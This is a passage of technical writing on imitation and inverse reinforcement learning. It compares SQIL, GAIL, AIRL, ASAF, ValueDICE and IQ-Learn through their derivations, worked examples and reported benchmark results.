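Reddy and colleagues compared SQIL with behavioural cloning and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. In two of the tests, the learner started somewhere the demonstrations did not cover.

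In Car Racing, a driving game with image observations, each method learned from 20 demonstrations. From the usual start, cloning averaged a score of 698 and SQIL averaged 704, the same as the expert. The learners were then trained with the car initially rotated 90 degrees so that it faced off the track. SQIL learned to make a tight turn through the grass and rejoin the road, scoring 375 against the expert's 480. Cloning scored −45, below the −21 for random actions, because it tended to drive straight into the grass.

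GAIL scored −97 from the rotated start and −66 from the usual one, where random actions scored −68. Both GAIL and SQIL used deep Q-learning, so Reddy and colleagues attribute the gap between them to the difficulty of training a classifier on images. But GAIL failed even on the easy version of the task, so these results can't show how SQIL compares with an adversarial method that works.

Lunar Lander, in which the learner has to set down a spacecraft, is a better comparison because the state is a short list of numbers and GAIL does learn. The researchers also removed parts of SQIL one at a time. The table gives each method's best success rate over 100 consecutive training episodes, averaged over five runs:

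| Method | Unfamiliar start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GAIL, corrected for episode endings | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, original | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Behavioral cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| SQIL without its own transitions ($\lambda_{\mathrm{samp}} = 0$) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL without next states ($\gamma = 0$) | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| SQIL with transitions from random actions | 0.47 | 0.82 |
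| Regularised cloning | 0.66 | 0.89 |

Every method does well from the usual starting states, so nearly all of SQIL's advantage comes from recovering from unfamiliar ones. That recovery depends on experience of the environment. With demonstrations alone, SQIL does hardly better than cloning, even though the full version gave the learner's own transitions a weight of only one in a million. Such a small weight is probably enough because nothing else in the loss determines the Q-values of actions the expert never took. Having the learner collect the transitions itself also helps, since random actions cover fewer of the states it will meet.

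Regularised cloning does much worse than SQIL from the unfamiliar start, although the researchers had expected similar results. They suggest that the penalty on $V(s_0)$ is the cause. If so, SQIL succeeds partly because it drops this term, and the derivation explains where the constant rewards come from better than why they work so well.

The original GAIL beats SQIL on this task, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to luck. In the version they used, the learned reward is always negative and an ended episode is worth 0, so the learner gains by ending the episode quickly, which landing does. Their main comparison uses a corrected GAIL that also learns a reward for ended episodes. SQIL also values an ended episode at 0. Its rewards are never negative, which should encourage the learner to stay in the air, but it still landed 89% of the time.

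A bias in the other direction appeared on Atari. SQIL beat cloning and the corrected GAIL on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. But the original GAIL, whose always-positive reward encourages survival, matched SQIL on Space Invaders and beat it on Breakout. Both games give the player several lives and signal an ending after each one, so encouraging survival happened to suit them.

SQIL beat cloning and performed about as well as GAIL on Humanoid and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots with continuous actions. This comparison is looser than the others because the figures for cloning and GAIL came from earlier published results, while SQIL's came from its best ten consecutive training episodes.

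Garg and colleagues later got weaker results from SQIL. They found it uncompetitive on simulated robots with a single demonstration, and also when the learner had no access to the environment, which agrees with the Lunar Lander ablation. They report that on Atari, with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn reached three to seven times the normalised score of earlier methods such as SQIL.

### A reward that shrinks as the learner improves

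SQIL gives the learner's transitions a reward of 0 however good they are. As the learner improves, the buffer fills with expert-like transitions that carry this reward, and the same action in the same state then appears with a reward of 1 in one half of the batch and 0 in the other. Q can't fit both, so it fits a weighted average. If $d_E$ is the frequency of a state-action pair in the demonstrations and $d_L$ its frequency among the learner's transitions, the effective reward is

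$$\frac{d_E}{d_E + \lambda_{\mathrm{samp}}\,d_L}.$$

The effective reward for an expert's action starts at 1, before the learner tries the action, and falls to $1/(1+\lambda_{\mathrm{samp}})$ when the learner takes it as often as the expert does. Reddy and colleagues give this value, one half at the default setting, as the floor, but the reward can fall below it for a state-action pair that the learner visits more often than the expert. In Car Racing, where they set $\lambda_{\mathrm{samp}}$ to 0.01, the floor was about 0.99.

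The floor exists because each batch is half demonstrations. If SQIL drew at random from the whole buffer, 1,000 demonstrated transitions would soon be mixed with 99,000 expert-like ones from the learner, and the effective reward would be 0.01. It would keep falling towards 0 as training continued, until the expert's behaviour earned no more reward than any other.

Garg and colleagues object that rewards of 1 and 0 make SQIL's result depend on how the algorithm samples its data, and that SQIL has no unique point of convergence. The effective reward does depend on sampling, and each change in the policy changes $d_L$ and therefore the reward.

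A task with a single step and two actions shows the effect. Suppose the expert always picks action a. If the learner picks it with probability $p$, the effective reward for a is $1/(1+\lambda_{\mathrm{samp}}\,p)$ and the reward for b is 0. The soft policy then requires

$$p = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{1+\lambda_{\mathrm{samp}}\,p}\Big).$$

The solution is about 0.65 with $\lambda_{\mathrm{samp}} = 1$, 0.73 with 0.01, and 0.54 with 10. Training has an end point in this small case, but its location depends on how the data are weighted, and none of these policies matches an expert who always picks $a$. A lower temperature would bring the learner closer to the expert. In longer tasks, many such quantities change at once, and there is no general proof that they converge.

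Reddy and colleagues had already acknowledged the decay, and they write that they have not proved that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations. They defend SQIL by reporting that performance did not degrade if they stopped training once the squared soft Bellman error had reached its minimum. They add that adversarial methods also balance expert and learner data, and that one of them tends to need early stopping too. Garg and colleagues report weaker results for SQIL that are consistent with their objection, but these results come from comparing whole algorithms and so don't isolate the effect of the changing reward. AdRIL, an extension of SQIL, changes the reward scheme by giving transitions from the learner's earlier policies a negative reward that decays over time.

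### The training reward and the implicit reward

SQIL involves two rewards that are easy to confuse. The first is the constant that the programmer writes into the buffer, which depends only on whether the transition came from the expert (1) or the agent (0). The second is the implicit reward, which comes from applying the inverse soft Bellman operator to the trained Q-function. Neither needs a separate reward model.

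If training fitted the data perfectly, the implicit reward would equal the effective reward, which is usually between $1/(1+\lambda_{\mathrm{samp}})$ and 1 for what the expert did and 0 for everything else the learner tried. It would show whether the expert took an action, but almost nothing about why. In chess, a routine recapture and the winning move would get about the same reward. A neural network does not fit the data perfectly, so its implicit reward will vary more, but the variation comes from how the network generalises and where training stopped. RCAL lets rewards differ more between expert actions because it sets no target for them and only penalises their size.

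Reddy and colleagues leave recovering the expert's reward to future work, and suggest doing so by replacing the constants in the soft Bellman error with a parameterised reward function. That would give SQIL the separate reward model it was designed to avoid.

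## Distribution matching with GAIL, AIRL, ASAF and ValueDICE

There is no proof that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure. Distribution matching methods train directly for this match. Four such methods, GAIL, AIRL, ASAF and ValueDICE, were published between 2016 and 2020. They differ in how many networks they train and in whether training yields a usable reward.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to a distance

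With few demonstrations and no restriction on the reward, IRL overfits, so Ho and Ermon subtract a convex penalty $\psi(r)$, called a regulariser, from its objective:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

This expression is concave in the reward and convex in the policy's occupancy measure, so swapping the maximum and the minimum doesn't change the solution. After the swap, the inner problem is to find the reward that best separates a given policy from the expert. Its value measures how far apart the two are:

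$$\min_\pi \; d_\psi(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) - H(\pi), \qquad d_\psi(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) = \max_r \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)r(s,a) - \psi(r).$$

Inferring a reward and then training on it therefore gives the same policy as minimising the distance $d_\psi$ directly, with the entropy bonus included.

Without a penalty on the reward, any mismatch lets the reward grow without limit, so the learner has to match the expert exactly. IRL is then the dual of finding the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The reward of each state-action pair is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint for that pair, and the classical IRL loop adjusts these multipliers on each pass. Exact matching is impractical in large tasks, because the recordings cover few state-action pairs and the learner would have to avoid all the others.

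A penalty or limit on the reward relaxes the constraint, and its form determines the distance. Take a task with a single step in which the expert steers left 80% of the time and right 20%, while the learner picks each half the time. The table gives the reward that solves the inner problem, treating the two actions as one unit apart:

| Limit or penalty on the reward | Resulting distance | Reward for left | Reward for right |
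|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite unless the two match | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Between −1 and 1 | Twice the total variation | 1 | −1 |
| Changes by at most 1 per unit of distance | Wasserstein-1, or earth-mover | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Half the average squared reward on expert data | Half the chi-squared divergence | 0.375 | −1.5 |
| GAIL's penalty | Jensen-Shannon, up to a constant | 0.955 | 0.336 |

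Garg and colleagues give the three middle pairings in general form. In the chi-squared case, setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $r = 1 - \rho_\pi/\rho_E$, and substituting this back gives half the sum of $(\rho_E - \rho_\pi)^2/\rho_E$.

Older apprenticeship-learning methods also fit this scheme. They allow only rewards that are weighted sums of hand-chosen features, so they match only the averages of those features. Ho and Ermon point out that the learner may fail to imitate the expert if no such reward explains the expert's behaviour.

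### GAIL

GAIL's penalty is the average of $r - \log(1 - e^{-r})$ over the expert's data, for positive rewards. Substituting $D = 1 - e^{-r}$ into the inner problem turns it into

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))],$$

which is the objective for training a classifier, or discriminator, to output the probability $D$ that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which makes no difference to the algorithm.) GAIL repeats three steps:

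1. Run the current policy to collect trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step that improves the discriminator on these trajectories and the demonstrations.
3. Take one reinforcement-learning step on the policy, with $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as the reward.

GAIL needs less computation than classical IRL because it updates the policy only once between reward updates. It does this with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update.

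The best discriminator for a given policy is $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$. In the steering example this is 0.615 for left and 0.286 for right, so left earns the higher reward and the learner shifts towards it. Once the learner also steers left 80% of the time, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions, so both earn $\log 2 = 0.693$. A new learner trained on this final reward would have no reason to prefer left, because the reward measured only the difference between the first learner and the expert, which is now zero. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

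The discriminator is constant only if the entropy bonus has zero weight, as it did in all but one of Ho and Ermon's tasks. With a positive weight, the learner ends up somewhat more random than the expert, and the discriminator still favors the expert's actions just enough to offset the bonus. In practice, the discriminator also stops short of 0.5 because training is finite, but the remaining gap reflects the last policy's errors as much as the expert's goals.

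GAIL trains a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is a separate reward model during training, but only the policy is useful afterwards.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 4,516 with four demonstrations, compared with 4,463 for the expert and −494 for behavioural cloning. On Humanoid, GAIL scored 10,201 with 80 demonstrations, slightly above the expert's 9,575, while cloning reached only 5,661 with 240. The exception was Reacher, in which a simple arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL averaged −67, worse than both random actions (−43) and cloning (−11).

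GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training on Humanoid took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million in total. Ho and Ermon say GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the expert from the true reward.

### AIRL

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the discriminator so that its reward survives convergence. Fu and colleagues build the policy's own action probability into it:

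$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Training the discriminator adjusts only $f$, since $\pi(a \mid s)$ is already known. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$. The second term, averaged over the policy's actions, is an entropy bonus, so the policy step is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $f$ as the reward.

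At convergence $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but now this means $f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a \mid s)$. In the steering example, $f$ ends at −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so a new learner would still prefer left.

This version of $f$ contains nothing beyond the expert's policy, however. It equals $Q - V$, known as the advantage, and it rewards an action for being what the expert would have done in the original environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two trained functions:

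$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

In $f$, $g$ is the reward term and the rest is a shaping term. The shaping term changes the reward at each step but not the optimal policy, because the $h$ terms from successive steps cancel along a trajectory, leaving only the starting state's. If transitions are deterministic, setting $g = r$ and $h = V$ makes $f$ equal to $\log\pi_E$, by the soft Bellman equation.

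Many other choices do too, because $g$ can absorb any shaping. Fu and colleagues restrict $g$ to depend on the state alone. They prove that $g$ and $h$ then equal the true reward and the soft value, each up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are linked closely enough by shared predecessors. On randomly generated tasks with 16 states and four actions, the restricted $g$ recovered the true reward, while a $g$ that could depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage. The restricted reward also worked better when Fu and colleagues changed the environment after training.

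Restricting AIRL's reward to depend only on the state can hurt imitation. With 50 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version, 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. On Ant, a four-legged robot, GAIL did slightly better than unrestricted AIRL, at 1,359 to 1,239. Fu and colleagues consider the difference between AIRL and GAIL negligible on tasks like these, where the environment does not change.

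AIRL trains a policy, a reward term and a shaping term. One can use the learned reward to train a new policy, but it is a separate model with its own parameters.

### ASAF

If AIRL's $f$ ends up as the logarithm of the expert's policy, one might as well train a policy in its place. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, do this and drop the reinforcement-learning step. Their method, ASAF, uses two policies: $\pi_G$, which stays fixed while it generates trajectories, and $\tilde\pi$, which is the only thing trained. The discriminator compares how likely each policy is to produce a trajectory $\tau$:

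$$D(\tau) = \frac{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \prod_t \pi_G(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities would appear in every product, so they cancel, and the method does not need to know them. Dividing the top and bottom by the first product gives a logistic function of a log-ratio:

$$D(\tau) = \sigma(u(\tau)), \qquad u(\tau) = \sum_t \log\frac{\tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_G(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

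The loss is the ordinary one for a two-class classifier:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\sigma(u(\tau))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_G}\big[\log\sigma(-u(\tau))\big].$$

DPO later used a similar logistic loss on policy log-ratios, but with pairs of responses that people had ranked.

Each round starts with $\tilde\pi = \pi_G$, so $u = 0$ and the discriminator outputs 0.5. Training then makes the expert's trajectories more likely under $\tilde\pi$ and the learner's less likely. Barde and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough policy, the loss is lowest when $\tilde\pi$ produces trajectories with the same probabilities as the expert, whatever $\pi_G$ is. The round ends by copying $\tilde\pi$ into $\pi_G$. In the steering example, the best discriminator outputs 0.615 for left. Since $\pi_G$ picks left half the time, only $\tilde\pi(\text{left}) = 0.8$ gives that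 output, so one perfectly trained round would recover the expert. In practice, each round makes a limited number of passes over the data before the copy.

Like behavioral cloning, this is supervised learning of action probabilities, but it also trains on the learner's own trajectories, which provide a training signal in states the expert never visited.

Whole trajectories are awkward to train on when episodes are long or vary in length, so Barde and colleagues also train on shorter windows. In ASAF-1, the variant with a one-step window, the discriminator becomes $\tilde\pi/(\tilde\pi + \pi_G)$, which is AIRL's discriminator with $f = \log\tilde\pi$. The shortcut assumes that the learner and the expert visit each state equally often, which is false until the learner matches the expert.

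Another variant, ASQF, avoids this assumption by training an unnormalised function $f(s,a)$ and computing the policy as $\exp f$ divided by its sum over actions. The best $f$ for a given $\pi_G$ is

$$f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a \mid s) + \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_G(s)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_G$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit the state. Barde and colleagues say that $f$ plays the role of the expert's soft Q-function. It does give the right policy, but its last term is a state-dependent offset that has nothing to do with future reward. The inverse soft Bellman operator would turn $f$ into a reward that changed whenever the learner did. Once the learner matched the expert, the offset would be zero and the implied reward would be just $\log\pi_E$.

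ASAF therefore produces a policy, and the only reward one can recover from it is the log-probability of the expert's action. Barde and colleagues leave learning robust rewards to future work.

ASAF was tested with 10 demonstrations on small control tasks, 25 on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and 150 on Pommerman, a game in which players lay bombs. On the small tasks, all versions of ASAF quickly reached the expert's performance and stayed there, while GAIL, AIRL and SQIL occasionally dropped. On MuJoCo, ASAF-1 performed well on every robot, but full-trajectory ASAF struggled because it had to collect several complete episodes before each update. In Pommerman, the ASAF methods beat GAIL, AIRL and SQIL, but behavioural cloning also beat all three, so the result is weak evidence that the discriminator helps. ASQF worked on small tasks and failed on Pommerman, where each observation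 has 960 numbers.

Barde and colleagues also tested on Ant whether ASAF-1 copies its demonstrator or merely learns to score well. They gave it 25 demonstrations from experts scoring about 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 5,000, and in each case its score closely followed the demonstrator's.

### ValueDICE

GAIL, AIRL and ASAF all need new trajectories from the current policy for each update to the discriminator. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, remove this requirement, and with it the explicit reward. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, minimises the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. A standard identity, the Donsker-Varadhan representation, expresses the divergence as a maximum over functions $x$:

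$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = \max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[x(s,a)] - \log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big].$$

The best $x$ is the log density ratio $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, up to a constant. The average over $\rho_\pi$ is what calls for new trajectories. To eliminate it, Kostrikov and colleagues replace $x$ with a Bellman difference,

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}[\nu(s',a')],$$

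and train $\nu$ instead. Adding up this difference along a trajectory, with discounting, leaves only the starting value. For example, suppose that $\nu$ is 3, 2 and 5 over three steps, the episode then ends with a value of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The sum is $(3 - 1.8) + 0.9\,(2 - 4.5) + 0.81 \times 5 = 3$. The objective becomes

$$\min_\pi \max_\nu \; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[\nu(s_0,a_0)] - \log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big],$$

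which needs only the demonstrations and a set of starting states. The policy supplies the actions $a_0$ and $a'$, but nobody has to run it.

The trained $\nu$ satisfies $\nu - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu'] = \log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, where $\nu'$ is the value at the next step, so it is a Q-function. The log-ratio is its per-step cost, which is high where the learner goes more often than the expert, and the policy learns to choose actions with a low $\nu$. $\nu$ therefore replaces both GAIL's discriminator and the value function that a reinforcement-learning algorithm would normally train alongside the policy. Kostrikov and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, ValueDICE is the first adversarial imitation algorithm to learn a Q-function directly without learning or defining explicit rewards.

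ValueDICE has an implicit reward, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu'] - \nu$, which is the inverse Bellman operator applied to $-\nu$, without the entropy term. This reward equals $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, so, like GAIL's, it becomes constant when the learner matches the expert. Removing the reward network is therefore not enough to recover an informative reward.

On MuJoCo tasks with a single demonstration, ValueDICE matched or beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic, a more data-efficient relative of GAIL, on every task except Walker2d. GAIL made no progress with the same amount of interaction with the environment. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE still learned fastest, but behavioral cloning also reached the expert's level. With one demonstration and no access to the environment, ValueDICE beat cloning.

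### Objections to ValueDICE

*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) raises three objections to ValueDICE. The best established is that its gradients are biased, which Kostrikov and colleagues had already acknowledged. The objective takes the logarithm of an average over all the demonstrations, but each training step uses only a small batch, and averaging the logarithms from many batches gives a different result. If $e^x$ is 1 for half of the data and 9 for the rest, the correct value is $\log 5 = 1.61$, while batches of one would give 1.10 on average. Using one sampled next state and action inside the exponential adds another bias. Kostrikov and colleagues found that simple biased gradients worked well enough in their experiments, but the physics simulator they used had little or no randomness in its transitions, so those experiments are a weak test of the next-state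 bias.

The objection about resets is that the terms along a trajectory may not fully cancel. If an episode stops after $T$ steps and the network assigns the next state a nonzero value, $\gamma^T$ times that value is left over. In the three-step example, a final value of 4 instead of 0 would change the sum from 3 to 0.08. Marking ended episodes with a special state, as ValueDICE does, doesn't force the network to assign that state a value of 0. The error shrinks as episodes get longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is 0.61 after 50 steps but only 0.00004 after 1,000.

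When demonstrations are scarce, ValueDICE makes the learner's past transitions 10% of both distributions. Sun and colleagues also object to this, arguing that the optimum may then not be the expert. They seem mistaken about the exact optimum. Both mixtures contain the same past transitions, so they are equal only if the learner and the expert are equal, as Kostrikov and colleagues note. But mixing shrinks the measured divergence, so a small value is weaker evidence of a close match.

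SoftDICE, the proposed fix, replaces the KL divergence with the earth-mover distance, which has no logarithms or exponentials of averages. It also adds an entropy bonus over the expert's states and drops the next-state value when an episode ends. Dropping that value assumes that the value after every episode's end is 0, an assumption that Al-Hafez and colleagues criticise in IQ-Learn. Sun and colleagues report that SoftDICE recovers the expert's policy from one demonstration without further interaction and outperforms ValueDICE on MuJoCo.

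In SoftDICE, the policy still minimises the same quantity that $\nu$ maximises, and in practice the two are updated in turn. Garg and colleagues blame this arrangement for much of the difficulty of training such methods. If $\nu$ has not yet adjusted to the latest policy, the policy's next update uses an outdated estimate of where it differs from the expert. In 2021, *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation* tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with four sets of demonstrations, produced by different reinforcement-learning algorithms. ValueDICE's success varied with the set, and it failed on some, but the experiment can't show whether the alternating updates were the cause. IQ-Learn avoids the alternation when actions are discrete, because the best policy for a given soft Q-function has a closed form.

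## How IQ-Learn reduces inverse reinforcement learning to fitting one Q-function

Inverse reinforcement learning has two unknowns, a reward and a policy. Garg and colleagues rewrite the problem so that both follow from one soft Q-function. With discrete actions, training then means adjusting that function to increase a single objective.

### Eliminating the reward and the policy

The starting point is the penalised IRL objective from distribution matching:

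$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

Garg and colleagues eliminate the reward by replacing it with $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q$, the inverse soft Bellman operator applied to a Q-function. Because the operator is one-to-one, this substitution does not change the problem.

The learner's reward and entropy then simplify:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\mathcal{T}^\pi Q] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[V^\pi(s) - \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V^\pi(s_0)].$$

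The first equality holds because $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$ over the policy's actions. The second uses the same cancellation as ValueDICE, which leaves only the starting state's value. In the earlier two-state example, an agent in state 1 gets 1.40 in expected reward and entropy from its first action and a discounted 0.91 from state 2. The total, 2.31, is the soft value of state 1.

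The objective is now

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')]\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V^\pi(s_0)] - \psi(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q).$$

This expression no longer contains the learner's occupancy measure, so it can be evaluated without running the policy. Apart from the penalty, the policy affects it only through $V^\pi$, which both remaining terms subtract. The policy that minimises it therefore has the highest $V^\pi$ in every state. Since $V^\pi(s)$ equals $V(s)$ minus the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi_Q$, that policy is $\pi_Q = \exp(Q - V)$ for any Q.

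Substituting $\pi_Q$ leaves one unknown:

$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)],$$

where $\phi$ combines the expert's reward with the penalty on it. The term $V(s_0)$ is the most reward and entropy that any policy could collect from the starting state. Classical IRL needs its inner loop to find this quantity, whereas IQ-Learn computes it with a log-sum-exp. On a small grid world, Garg and colleagues found IQ-Learn more than three times faster than the classical method.

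### Which penalties the derivation allows

The penalty has to be an average over the expert's data, $\psi(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g(r(s,a))]$, with $g$ convex. The final objective then uses the concave function $\phi(x) = x - g(x)$.

The closed-form policy also requires that $\phi$ never decrease, which means the penalty may not grow faster than the reward. Otherwise a policy could lower the objective by departing from $\pi_Q$, because that would raise the computed reward and raise the penalty by even more.

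The same condition makes the final objective concave in Q. The log-sum-exp is convex, so the implicit reward $Q - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ is concave, and a non-decreasing concave function of a concave function is concave. Any local maximum over Q-values is therefore global, and a strongly convex penalty makes the solution unique. These guarantees apply to a table of Q-values, but a neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so training one can still stop at a poor solution.

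The most common version of IQ-Learn uses a squared penalty,

$$\psi(r) = c\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r(s,a)^2], \qquad \phi(x) = x - c\,x^2,$$

which minimises the chi-squared divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, multiplied by $1/(4c)$. Garg and colleagues write the weight as $\alpha$ in their summary of distances but as $1/(4\alpha)$ in the algorithm and appendix, so a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger penalty in one place and a weaker one in the other. Here $c$ is always the weight itself.

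This $\phi$ rises only until $x = 1/(2c)$ and then falls, so it violates the condition for large rewards. Garg and colleagues show that the solution is safe anyway. For any policy, the best reward is

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{2c}\Big(1 - \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\Big),$$

which can never exceed $1/(2c)$. A unique solution therefore still exists, but the objective may not be concave at Q-functions whose rewards go above this limit, and training can pass through such functions on the way.

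The penalty also keeps the learner from matching the expert exactly. In the single-step task where the expert steers left 80% of the time, the best Q-function with $c = 0.5$ makes the learner steer left 68% of the time, with a reward of 0.15 for left and −0.60 for right. With $c = 0.05$, the learner steers left 78% of the time. The entropy bonus favours randomness, and a weaker penalty lets the reward offset more of it. Lowering the temperature, which is the weight on the entropy bonus, has the same effect on the policy as lowering $c$. Garg and colleagues used weights of 0.01 or less.

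Other choices of $\phi$ minimise other distances. For total variation, Garg and colleagues limit Q to a fixed range. For the earth-mover distance, they penalise steep gradients, but this was harder to stabilise on complex tasks. On Lunar Lander with one demonstration, the chi-squared, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger divergences gave similar results, and the standard form of the KL divergence did worse. Garg and colleagues also propose $\phi(x) = -e^{-x}$, which minimises the same KL divergence as ValueDICE without taking the logarithm of an average, the operation that biases ValueDICE's gradients. This choice scored about as well as ValueDICE's formula.

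### The training procedure

With discrete actions, IQ-Learn needs one network, which outputs a Q-value for each action. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of the expert's transitions and, if the environment is available, an equally large batch of the learner's.
2. Compute $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ with the log-sum-exp, and the implicit reward $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$.
3. Take one gradient step on Q to increase the objective.
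4. If the environment is available, act according to $\exp(Q - V)$ and store the new transitions.

With continuous actions, each round also updates the policy network with one soft actor-critic step. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn adds fewer than 15 lines of code to standard soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic.

The policy step resembles ValueDICE's alternation but updates the policy in a different direction. ValueDICE's policy follows the gradient of the objective itself, and for rewards above $1/(2c)$ such a gradient can point away from $\pi_Q$. The soft actor-critic step always reduces the KL divergence to $\pi_Q$. Garg and colleagues argue that this guarantees convergence with enough steps, while adversarial updates have no such guarantee.

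The term $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$ calls for a further choice. An estimate from recorded starting states alone led the network to overfit the values of those few states. Garg and colleagues therefore use the cancellation in reverse. For the occupancy measure $\mu$ of any policy,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big],$$

so the data for this term can come from the expert, the learner or both.

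### With demonstrations alone, cloning plus a penalty

An offline learner has only the expert's data, so $\mu = \rho_E$. Without a penalty, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a \mid s)\big].$$

This is the likelihood that behavioral cloning maximises. The discount factor and the next state cancel, so the objective does not depend on the transition probabilities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same result and notes that the unpenalised objective, like cloning, does not determine the reward.

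With the squared penalty, the offline loss is

$$\min_Q \; -\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a \mid s)\big] + c\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Offline, the dynamics enter the loss only through the reward penalty. The loss is the regularised cloning loss from which Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL, with the penalty applied only to demonstrations. Garg and colleagues point out that it also has the form of conservative Q-learning with every reward set to zero. Conservative Q-learning is a method for learning from recorded data with known rewards.

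For a deterministic expert and a table of Q-values, even the penalty makes no difference to the policy. Suppose each demonstrated state has a soft value equal to the discounted sum of the cloning losses $-\log\pi_Q(a \mid s)$ from that state onward. Every demonstrated action then has an implicit reward of zero, so the penalty vanishes and the cloned policy does not change. With a deterministic expert, any advantage over cloning must therefore come from how the penalty affects a neural network's generalisation.

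Such an advantage appeared on simple tasks. Garg and colleagues trained offline on CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander with between 1 and 15 demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step of each recording, or every fifth on Lunar Lander. They tested each policy on 300 new episodes and repeated everything with ten random seeds. IQ-Learn scored higher than cloning, ValueDICE and two other offline methods. With one demonstration, it matched the expert on Acrobot and nearly did on CartPole.

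Another experiment used CartPole with $\gamma = 0$, which removes the next state from the loss. Training became unstable and returns fell sharply, whereas training with $\gamma = 0.99$ converged. At $\gamma = 0$ the penalty still applies, but to Q itself, so the experiment compares two penalties on one easy task, not IQ-Learn with plain cloning.

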